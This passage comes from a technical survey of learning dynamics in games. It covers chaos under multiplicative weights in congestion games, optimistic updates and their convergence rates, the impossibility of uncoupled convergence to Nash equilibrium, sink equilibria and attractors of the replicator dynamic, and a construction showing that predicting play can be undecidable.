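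The proof for $p < 1/2$ looks at three rounds in a row. Choose a starting share $x$ between $3p-1$ and $p$, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the shares in the next two rounds. Over three rounds, the log-odds change by

$$\eta(3p - x - x_1 - x_2).$$

A is the better action at first, so a huge step brings $x_1$ close to 1. The sum $x+x_1+x_2$ is then greater than $3p$, so the share is lower after three rounds than at the start, even though it rose in the first round. By a theorem of Li, Yorke and two colleagues, such a rule must have a cycle of length three, which implies cycles of every length, as well as chaos. Swapping the two actions gives the proof for $p > 1/2$.

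When $p = 1/2$, no starting share lies between $3p-1$ and $p$, and the behavior is simpler. If $\eta$ is above the threshold of 8, almost all starting points lead to a cycle of length two. With $\eta = 10$, for example, the share of A alternates between 14.5% and 85.5%.

For $p = 0.45$, simulations show the cycle of length two splitting into a cycle of length four at a step of about 25, and a cycle of length three at about 55.5. Steps of this size may seem unrealistic when payoffs are at most 1. But in a traffic model, the effective step also depends on the number of travellers. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, study two roads whose costs are proportional to their traffic. If the amount of traffic is $N$ and each unit of cost multiplies a road's weight by $1-\varepsilon$, the dynamics are those above with

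$$\eta = N\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $p = 0.45$, the equilibrium becomes unstable once $N$ exceeds about 77. Heavier traffic can therefore destabilise a learning rule that works well when traffic is light.

### The statistics of chaotic play

The average share of A over time is always $p$ in this game, even when play is chaotic. The log-odds can't grow without limit, because they fall whenever $x$ is above $p$ and rise whenever $x$ is below $p$. Since they change by $\eta(p-x)$ per round, the average of $p-x$ must go to zero. In the table, the two shares in the final cycle average 45%.

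Low regret doesn't follow from this. Both actions have the same average payoff, $p(1-p)$, but the population earns only $x(1-x)$ in each round. Its average regret is therefore the long-run average of

$$(x-p)^2.$$

For $p = 0.45$ and $\eta = 12$, the population earns 0.082 per round, while either fixed action would have earned 0.248. The general regret bound doesn't rule this out, because for $\eta = 12$ it allows an average regret above 1, more than the largest possible payoff. In the traffic model, each road's average cost equals its equilibrium cost, but the travellers' average cost is higher because most of them are on a road when it is crowded.

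Bielawski and colleagues use invariant measures, which are distributions that the update leaves unchanged, to describe how often play visits each part of the range. If a typical trajectory follows such a distribution in the long run, one can compute its average cost or regret without predicting any particular round. For a step of about 31.05 and $p$ of about 0.375, they find numerical evidence for a single distribution with a density, so play keeps moving over whole intervals. For a step of 26 and $p = 0.3868$, there are two stable cycles, of lengths four and six, so the long-run statistics depend on where the population starts.

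Extremely large steps can make behaviour more regular. Suppose $p = k/n$ in lowest terms. With such a step, nearly everyone chooses the same action in each round. The log-odds of A rise by about $\eta p$ when everyone is on B and fall by about $\eta(1-p)$ when everyone is on A, so after $k$ rounds on A and $n-k$ on B, the log-odds are back where they started. For $p = 1/3$, the population chooses A once, then B twice, and repeats. Bielawski and colleagues show that for any rational $p$ and a large enough step, a stable cycle of length $n$ attracts almost all starting points. Li–Yorke chaos still exists if $p \neq 1/2$, but only on a set of measure zero, which a simulation would almost never hit.

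### When players see only sampled actions

So far in this section, players have responded to their opponents' mixed strategies. If they see only the actions their opponents take, play can't stay even at a mixed equilibrium, such as the one in matching pennies. With $\eta = 0.1$, each observed action changes a player's log-odds by 0.2. At the even mix, the total relative entropy rises by about 0.01 per round on average, roughly 50 times the rise in the earlier step from $(0.6,\,0.5)$.

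*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) analyses this version of the rule with a fixed step size. If the game has an interior equilibrium with rational probabilities, the fraction of time that play spends in any region away from the boundary goes to zero.

*Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* (D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault, 2024) proves that, in general games, if the mixed strategies converge, the limit must be a Nash equilibrium with equalising payoffs. This means that all the actions a player uses earn the same against every combination of actions the opponents might draw, whereas in an ordinary mixed equilibrium they only have to earn the same on average. Equality on average isn't enough for convergence. Suppose one of a player's actions does better than another against some action the opponent might draw. Sooner or later the opponent will draw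 that action many times in a row, which changes the odds between the player's two actions by a large factor, so the strategies can't have converged.

Matching pennies has no equilibrium with equalising payoffs, so play never converges. If no two outcomes give a player the same payoff, play can converge only to strict equilibria. For two players, the equalising condition is the same as the weak stability that Kleinberg and colleagues found in congestion games, but for more players it is stronger than weak stability.

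Strict equilibria can lock play in. From any interior start, there is a positive probability that the players choose a given strict equilibrium in the first round and in every later round. The A/B game, where both players earn 2 at A and 1 at B, belongs to a class of coordination games in which D'Andrea and colleagues prove that play almost surely ends at one of the strict equilibria. From an even split, the replicator dynamic always leads to A. With sampled actions and $\eta = 1$, there is a chance of about 9% that both players choose B in the first round and never stop:

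$$\frac14\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}\Big(\frac{e^n}{1+e^n}\Big)^2 \approx 0.089.$$

The total probability of ending at B is higher, since play can also reach it later.

### Shrinking steps

If the step sizes shrink to zero but their sum diverges, they eventually fall below any stability threshold. As described earlier, exponential weights with suitable step sizes of this kind converge in congestion games with large populations. In zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, shrinking steps can stop the outward drift but can't make play converge to that equilibrium, because the total relative entropy never falls.

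For matching pennies, the total rises by at most $\eta_n^2$ in round $n$. With steps of $1/n$, it therefore rises by at most $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, over all rounds. If play starts at $(0.6,\,0.5)$, no action's probability ever drops below about 0.9%, and the players keep circling the equilibrium more and more slowly. With steps of $1/\sqrt n$, the sum of the squared steps is infinite, and play still approaches the boundary. Cheung notes that Bailey and Piliouras's 2018 result also allows step sizes that decrease mildly.

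### Optimistic updates

A small change to the rule reverses the spiral. The optimistic multiplicative weights update counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before:

$$x_a(t+1) \;\propto\; x_a(t)\,e^{\eta(2v_a(t)-v_a(t-1))}.$$

Over many rounds, the subtractions cancel every extra payoff except the latest. The score is then the cumulative payoff plus a second copy of the latest payoff, which serves as a forecast of the next round's payoff.

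The ordinary update lags behind the replicator dynamic because it leaves out a change of about $\tfrac12\eta^2\dot v$ in the scores. The optimistic update adds $\eta(v(t)-v(t-1))$, or about $\eta^2\dot v$. This is twice the missing amount, so the optimistic update leads the replicator dynamic by about as much as the ordinary update lags behind it. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies with $\eta = 0.1$, the optimistic update makes the distance to equilibrium shrink by 0.5% per round instead of growing by 0.5%, as it does under the ordinary update.

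Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, the total relative entropy falls in every round. The decrease is between $\eta^2/20$ and $5\eta^2/4$ times the sum of the players' payoff variances. If the equilibrium is unique, play converges to it. The proof requires very small steps, at most about 0.002 in matching pennies, although their illustrations use 0.2.

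*Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) proves convergence without assuming that the equilibrium is unique or interior. The result allows steps of up to 1/3 in matching pennies and extends to games where one player's loss is smooth, convex in that player's strategy and concave in the opponent's. Leonid Popov proved the corresponding result for gradient steps in 1980. The softmax version is harder because strategies also slow down near the boundary, so slow movement doesn't show that play is close to an equilibrium. With help from ChatGPT, Orabona found the argument that overcomes this difficulty.

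### How fast optimistic play converges

Convergence can be extremely slow if the equilibrium gives some action a small probability $\delta$. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that the relative entropy eventually falls exponentially, but that in the worst case the rate is proportional to a factor like

$$e^{-1/\delta}.$$

This factor is about 0.14 for $\delta = 0.5$ and 0.000045 for $\delta = 0.1$. They prove both an upper and a lower bound of this form, so a better analysis can't remove the exponential dependence on $1/\delta$. The dependence again comes from the payoff variance. A player who almost always chooses one action has a very small variance, even if the action is wrong, so the relative entropy hardly falls. When the equilibrium is near a corner, the players spend many rounds using such strategies. Convergence can also be slow when the equilibrium is evenly mixed, if payoffs barely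 respond to changes in strategy.

As a result, no bound on the distance after $T$ rounds holds for all games of a given size. Yang Cai and colleagues proved in 2024 that for every $T$ there is a game with two actions per player in which the players could still gain a substantial fixed amount by deviating after $T$ rounds. One can ask instead for the best round among the first $T$. For zero-sum games with two actions per player, an interior equilibrium and an even start, Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that the joint gain from deviating in the best round is at most of order

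$$\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T}}.$$

The earlier bound was of order $T^{-1/6}$. The new one is conjectured to extend to larger games. But even in the best round, strategies with near-equilibrium payoffs may be far from equilibrium. For every $T$, there is a game in which the relative entropy stays above 1/9 in all of the first $T$ rounds.

In zero-sum games, the players' average strategies under the optimistic rule approach equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$, as *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) summarises. The replicator dynamic has the same rate, whereas the general bound for ordinary multiplicative weights is $1/\sqrt T$. In games that aren't zero-sum, each player's total regret grows only like $\log T$ if everyone uses the optimistic rule. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) extends exponential convergence of the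 strategies themselves to harmonic games.

Optimism can also make play less stable. In the congestion game above, it turns a deviation $d_t$ from the equilibrium into approximately

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \eta\,p(1-p)\,(2d_t - d_{t-1}).$$

When successive deviations have opposite signs, the extra term makes the next correction larger, so the equilibrium is stable only for step sizes below $2/(3p(1-p))$, a third of the threshold for ordinary multiplicative weights. For $p = 0.45$, the limit drops from 8.08 to 2.69.

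## Can the long-run outcome be predicted in an arbitrary game?

No known method predicts where the replicator dynamic ends up in every game. Nash equilibrium can't serve as a general prediction, because no smooth learning rule that ignores the other players' payoffs converges to equilibrium in every game. Researchers have therefore tried to use the players' preferences alone to predict which sets attract play. This works in zero-sum games and some other classes, but not in general. In some games, no algorithm can always tell whether play will reach a given region.

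### Why no uncoupled rule always finds equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a dynamic uncoupled if each player's motion does not depend on the other players' payoff functions. They prove that no uncoupled dynamic converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The replicator dynamic is uncoupled. The theorem covers differential equations in which the current strategies and payoff functions determine the motion, and it assumes that the motion varies smoothly with the strategies and that convergence near the equilibrium is exponentially fast.

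One version of the proof uses Jordan's three-player matching pennies, with the actions relabelled so that player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player $i$ earns $a_i$ for choosing heads when the next player chooses tails, 1 for choosing tails when the next player chooses heads, and 0 otherwise. Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s probability of heads. In the only equilibrium, each player's mix makes the previous player indifferent:

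$$x_1 = \frac{a_3}{1+a_3}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{a_1}{1+a_1}, \qquad x_3 = \frac{a_2}{1+a_2}.$$

If every $a_i$ is 1, everyone mixes evenly. Raising only $a_3$ to 1.1 moves the equilibrium to $(0.524,\,0.5,\,0.5)$. A dynamic that converges to this equilibrium must leave player 1 at rest there. But player 1's motion doesn't depend on $a_3$, so player 1 must also be at rest at this point in the original game. The same holds for every value of $a_3$ close to 1. In the original game, therefore,

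$$\frac{\partial \dot x_1}{\partial x_1} = 0 \quad\text{at } (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12),$$

and likewise for the other two players. These three derivatives add up to the sum of the eigenvalues that govern small deviations. If deviations died out exponentially, all the eigenvalues would have negative real parts and the sum would be negative, but it is zero.

The volume argument for the replicator dynamic also used derivatives that equal zero, which came from the replicator equation. Hart and Mas-Colell derive theirs from what the players know, so their result doesn't require players to respond sensibly to payoffs.

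### Relaxing the assumptions

Someone who knew all the payoffs could move every player straight towards the equilibrium, but that rule wouldn't be uncoupled, because each player's moves would depend on the other players' payoffs. Uncoupled rules reach equilibrium in special classes such as two-player zero-sum games, where each player can infer the opponent's payoffs from their own. Some uncoupled rules also lead to correlated equilibria in every game.

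In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that random experimentation also helps. Players who remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach a pure equilibrium if one exists. Each player repeats their action if nobody changed actions between the two rounds and their own action was a best reply. Otherwise, they pick an action at random. This is more like blind search than learning, and it can take a very long time. Even for approximate equilibria, *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that the number of rounds any uncoupled procedure needs can grow exponentially with the number of players.

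Another option is to give players internal states besides their strategies. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, do this for a gradient rule. For any game with an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium, some version of their rule converges to that equilibrium from nearby, but every version fails to converge to an equilibrium in some other game.

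Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, drop the restriction on information and ask whether players could compute each step efficiently. Players who move straight towards one chosen equilibrium always converge to it, but calculating the direction is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture that if some dynamic converged to equilibrium in every game and each of its steps took polynomial time to compute, there would be a polynomial-time algorithm for finding Nash equilibria. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. The conjecture is hard to prove because a dynamic whose steps are easy to compute might still need exponentially many of them.

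### Preference graphs and sink equilibria

In 2019, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proposed treating the sets that attract play as the outcome of a game, and looking for them in the game's preference graph. Each node of this graph is a pure profile, which lists one action for each player. An arrow connects two profiles that differ only in one player's action and points to the one that player prefers. If the player is indifferent, arrows point both ways.

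A set of profiles is closed under better replies if no arrow leaves it. A sink equilibrium is a closed set that contains no smaller closed set, so a path of arrows leads from each of its profiles to every other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only sink equilibrium is mutual defection. The A/B game has two, one where both players choose A and one where both choose B. In matching pennies, the arrows form a cycle through all four profiles, so the only sink equilibrium is the set of all four.

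Here, an attractor is a set that play never leaves and that all play starting close enough approaches at a common minimum pace. It must contain no smaller set with these properties. The nearby starting points include those where some actions have zero probability. When only one player mixes, and only between two actions, the replicator dynamic follows the arrow between the two pure profiles. An attractor that contains a pure profile must therefore contain every profile reachable from it along arrows.

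Every attractor does contain a pure profile, because the volume argument rules out attractors in the interior of the game and of each subgame where somebody mixes. Following the arrows from that profile eventually leads to a sink equilibrium. Each attractor therefore contains at least one sink equilibrium, which means that there are only finitely many attractors. Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames proved this in 2023, and also stated two versions of Papadimitriou and Piliouras's idea as conjectures:

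- Each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium, and each sink equilibrium lies in an attractor.
- The attractors are exactly the spans of the sink equilibria. The span of a set of pure profiles consists of the mixed profiles under which only profiles in the set can occur.

### Where the graph is enough

Biggar and Shames (2023), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, prove the second, stronger version for zero-sum games with two players or a single population. A zero-sum game has only one sink equilibrium, and its span attracts all play that starts with every action in use. The sizes of the payoffs don't affect this attractor. In one of their examples, both players have actions a, b and c, and the sink equilibrium contains every profile except (a, a). Raising one of player 1's payoffs from 3 to 4 changes which actions player 1 uses in the Nash equilibrium,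 but not the attractor.

The attractor can be much larger than the set that play eventually approaches. In this example, play from interior starting points approaches the subgame of actions used in equilibrium, which is only part of the attractor. To see how this can happen, consider a game that isn't zero-sum, with player 1's payoff listed first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
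| Bottom | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Middle always earns player 2 1 more than right, so right dies out from every interior start. But arrows lead from each profile to every other, so the only attractor is the whole strategy space. Suppose player 1 almost certainly plays top, and player 2 starts with 1% right, one part in 100 million middle, and the rest left. The probability of right climbs to 98% by $t = 9.2$ before middle replaces it. Right takes even longer to die out when play starts with less middle, so play doesn't approach the set of states without right at a common pace.

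### Local sources

In *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) show that both conjectures are false in general. Their counterexamples use what they call local sources. Suppose a larger game contains the A/B game as a subgame and has a sink equilibrium that includes (A, B), where the players fail to coordinate. Since either player would gain by switching, the sink equilibrium also contains (A, A) and (B, B). But it might not contain (B, A), because no arrow within the subgame leads there.

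The curve described earlier, which separates the starting points that lead to A from those that lead to B, ends at (A, B). Play that starts on this curve converges to the interior equilibrium, however close to (A, B) it starts. An attractor that contains (A, B) must therefore also contain the interior equilibrium, which gives (B, A) positive probability, so the stronger conjecture is false.

In general, a local source is a pure or mixed profile that lies in the span of a sink equilibrium and is a rest point of the dynamic. There must also be a subgame, extending beyond the span, in which every player would gain by switching from this profile to any action not in use. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that if a sink equilibrium has a local source, its span isn't an attractor.

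For the weaker conjecture, they use a subgame in which three players each choose 0 or 1. All three earn 1 if an odd number of them choose 1, and nothing otherwise. From (0, 0, 0), any single switch raises everyone's payoff to 1, and then nobody wants to switch again. Arrows therefore never lead from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). But if all three players choose 1 with the same probability $w$, the replicator equation is

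$$\dot w = w(1-w)(1-2w)^2.$$

This is never negative. Play that starts just above $w = 0$ rises to 1/2, and play that starts just above 1/2 rises to 1. An attractor containing (0, 0, 0) must therefore contain the even mix, and so also (1, 1, 1). Biggar and Papadimitriou add actions to the game so that the two profiles lie in different sink equilibria, which then can't belong to separate attractors.

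This construction doesn't work for two players. If one profile of a two-player subgame is a source and another a sink, each player can switch in turn, and both switches follow arrows. Biggar and Papadimitriou instead build a chain of replicator paths between mixed rest points.

### Which sets are stable

Abbadi and colleagues ask when preferences determine stability for the replicator dynamic and other regularisers. They prove that the pure profiles in any stable set must be closed under better replies, apart from ties. The converse holds for subgames. If no arrow leaves a subgame, each action outside it earns less than every action inside it while the other players stay inside, so outside actions die out when play starts nearby. A strict equilibrium is the special case of a subgame with one profile.

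For other sets, the converse can fail. Abbadi and colleagues construct a game with three players and two actions each, whose eight profiles form the corners of a cube. Seven of them form a sink equilibrium, whose span is the top, right and back faces. The third player chooses between top and bottom, and would lose by switching to bottom at the one corner where that leads out of the set. But near the centre of the top face, the other two players mix, and the third player gains on average by switching to bottom. Play therefore leaves the span through the interior of the cube, for every regulariser they consider.

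To rule out such escapes, Abbadi and colleagues add up the payoff changes from single deviations. For a profile $\beta$ in the set and a profile $\alpha$ outside it, let

$$\Phi(\beta,\alpha) = \sum_i \big(u_i(\alpha_i;\,\beta_{-i}) - u_i(\beta)\big).$$

Each term is player $i$'s gain from switching to their action in $\alpha$ while the others stay at $\beta$. If $\Phi$ is negative for every such pair, the set's span is asymptotically stable. The proof for the replicator dynamic follows the probability $x_\alpha$ that the players draw $\alpha$, which is the product of their individual probabilities. Adding their replicator equations gives

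$$\frac{d}{dt}\log x_\alpha = \sum_\beta x_\beta\,\Phi(\beta,\alpha).$$

Near the span, almost all the weight is on profiles inside the set, so the sum is negative and every outside profile becomes less likely. For the replicator dynamic, a $\Phi$ that is never positive is enough if the set is also closed under better replies.

In the relabelled version of Jordan's game, let a win be worth 1 and a loss be worth $-1$. The sink equilibrium contains every profile except the two where all players make the same choice. From (heads, heads, tails) to all heads, only player 3 changes action and loses 2, so $\Phi = -2$. From (heads, tails, tails) to all heads, player 2 gains 2 and player 3 loses 2, so $\Phi = 0$. The other pairs also give $-2$ or 0, so the condition holds and the six profiles in the sink equilibrium span an attractor.

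Checking this condition takes time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but some stable sets fail it. Biggar and Papadimitriou's paper on sink equilibria gives a related test for two-player games, which uses the same sum but only checks two-by-two subgames with exactly three profiles in the sink equilibrium.

It is still an open question whether the span of a sink equilibrium must contain a local source if the span isn't an attractor. Abbadi and colleagues describe this as a conjecture of Biggar and Papadimitriou. Their cube shows that there need not be a pure local source, but the centre of its top face is a mixed local source, so the original conjecture could still be true.

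Even a complete list of attractors wouldn't describe all long-run behaviour. Abbadi and colleagues present four games with the same preference graph in which the only attractor is the whole strategy space. The games differ in a single payoff, but play approaches different parts of the boundary.

### Stable cycles

Preferences are enough to identify an attractor when a sink equilibrium is a simple cycle, with exactly one arrow leading out of each profile. In their 2026 paper on limit cycles, Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that the span of such a cycle is an attractor for any number of players. The result holds whatever the sizes of the payoffs, even in games that fail the condition on $\Phi$. Earlier proofs for Jordan's game required specific payoffs or symmetry.

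The proof uses the earlier result that a cycle is stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when it is stable for players who always choose the highest-scoring action. Such players can switch only along arrows, so if no arrow leads out of the cycle, they must keep following it. Biggar and Papadimitriou show that if the cycle has more than four profiles, the time spent at each one grows exponentially from lap to lap. The largest eigenvalue of the lap matrix is then above 1, and the cycle passes their stability test.

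A cycle of four profiles involves only two players with two actions each. Under the highest-score rule, the scores of these actions return to the same values after each lap. Play leaves the cycle only if some other action earns more over a whole lap, which happens exactly when that action would also earn more at the mixed rest point of the two-by-two subgame. Players can therefore follow the cycle forever, from an open set of starting scores, only if this rest point is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game.

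The test for longer sequences takes time polynomial in the sequence's length. But a stable sequence may visit the same profile several times per lap, and there is no known bound on its length, so the test doesn't give a complete search procedure.

### A game that simulates a computer

Andrade and colleagues prove that the replicator dynamic can simulate any computer program. Their proof builds on a system of polynomial differential equations by Robert Cardona and colleagues, which describes motion on a sphere in 18-dimensional space. The starting point encodes a program and its input, and the path from this point enters a certain region if and only if the program halts with a certain output.

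To turn this into a game, Andrade and colleagues first extend the equations beyond the sphere and shift the coordinates so that they stay positive. The equation for each $\frac{d}{dt}\log z_i$, where $z_i$ is a coordinate, is then a sum of monomials, meaning products of powers of the coordinates with constant coefficients. Next, they treat each monomial $m_j$ as a variable of its own. Its logarithm is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the coordinates, so

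$$\frac{d}{dt}\log m_j = r_j + \sum_l C_{jl}\,m_l$$

for some constants $r_j$ and $C_{jl}$. These are Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for interacting species.

The last step converts the sizes $m_j$ into shares of a population by adding one strategy of constant size 1. Let $x_0$ be that strategy's share and $x_j$ the share of strategy $j$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x_j}{x_0} = \frac{1}{x_0}\Big(r_j x_0 + \sum_l C_{jl}\,x_l\Big).$$

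The bracket is the payoff of strategy $j$ in a game where it earns $r_j$ against the added strategy and $C_{jl}$ against strategy $l$. The added strategy always earns zero. The shares therefore follow the replicator dynamic of this game, apart from the factor $1/x_0$, which changes the speed but not the path.

For a small example, take $\dot z = z - z^3$. Its monomial $m = z^2$ satisfies $\dot m = 2m(1-m)$. If $h = m/(1+m)$ is the corresponding share, then

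$$\dot h = \frac{2}{1-h}\,h(1-h)(1-2h),$$

which is the Hawk–Dove equation with a different speed. Convergence of $z$ to 1 becomes convergence to an even split of Hawks and Doves.

No algorithm can decide for every program and input whether the program will halt. So for the game that Andrade and colleagues construct, no algorithm can decide for every starting point and target region whether play will reach the region. They conclude that whether play converges to equilibrium can also be undecidable. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because the target regions in the proof encode the outputs of programs, and a special case of an undecidable problem may be decidable.

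For multiplicative weights, the proof covers only programs whose halting can be determined within a fixed number of steps, and a single step size works for all of them. The right step size depends on how long the computation can run, which nobody can calculate for every program. Whether multiplicative weights can simulate every program with a single step size is an open question. A proof might have to build the computation directly into the discrete rule.

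### Worst cases and typical games

The construction is very different from the games people usually study. It needs at most about $1.25\times10^{17}$ actions, although Andrade and colleagues expect that far fewer would do. It also needs unlimited precision, because infinitely many possible inputs correspond to starting points in a bounded space. Some of these points must be arbitrarily close together, so any fixed amount of noise would make some inputs indistinguishable.

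The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every game, but it doesn't establish how often prediction is difficult. Results about typical games are mixed. Andrade and colleagues cite experiments by Sanders and colleagues (2018) as evidence that chaos can be typical, but Abbadi and colleagues draw on work by Johnston and colleagues about games with many players and relatively few actions. Among such games with at least one pure equilibrium, the proportion in which arrows lead from every profile to a pure equilibrium approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of players grows. If a game has this property and no ties, the attractors of the replicator dynamic are exactly the strict equilibria. This doesn't guarantee that play from every starting point converges to one of them, and it doesn't cover games without a pure equilibrium.
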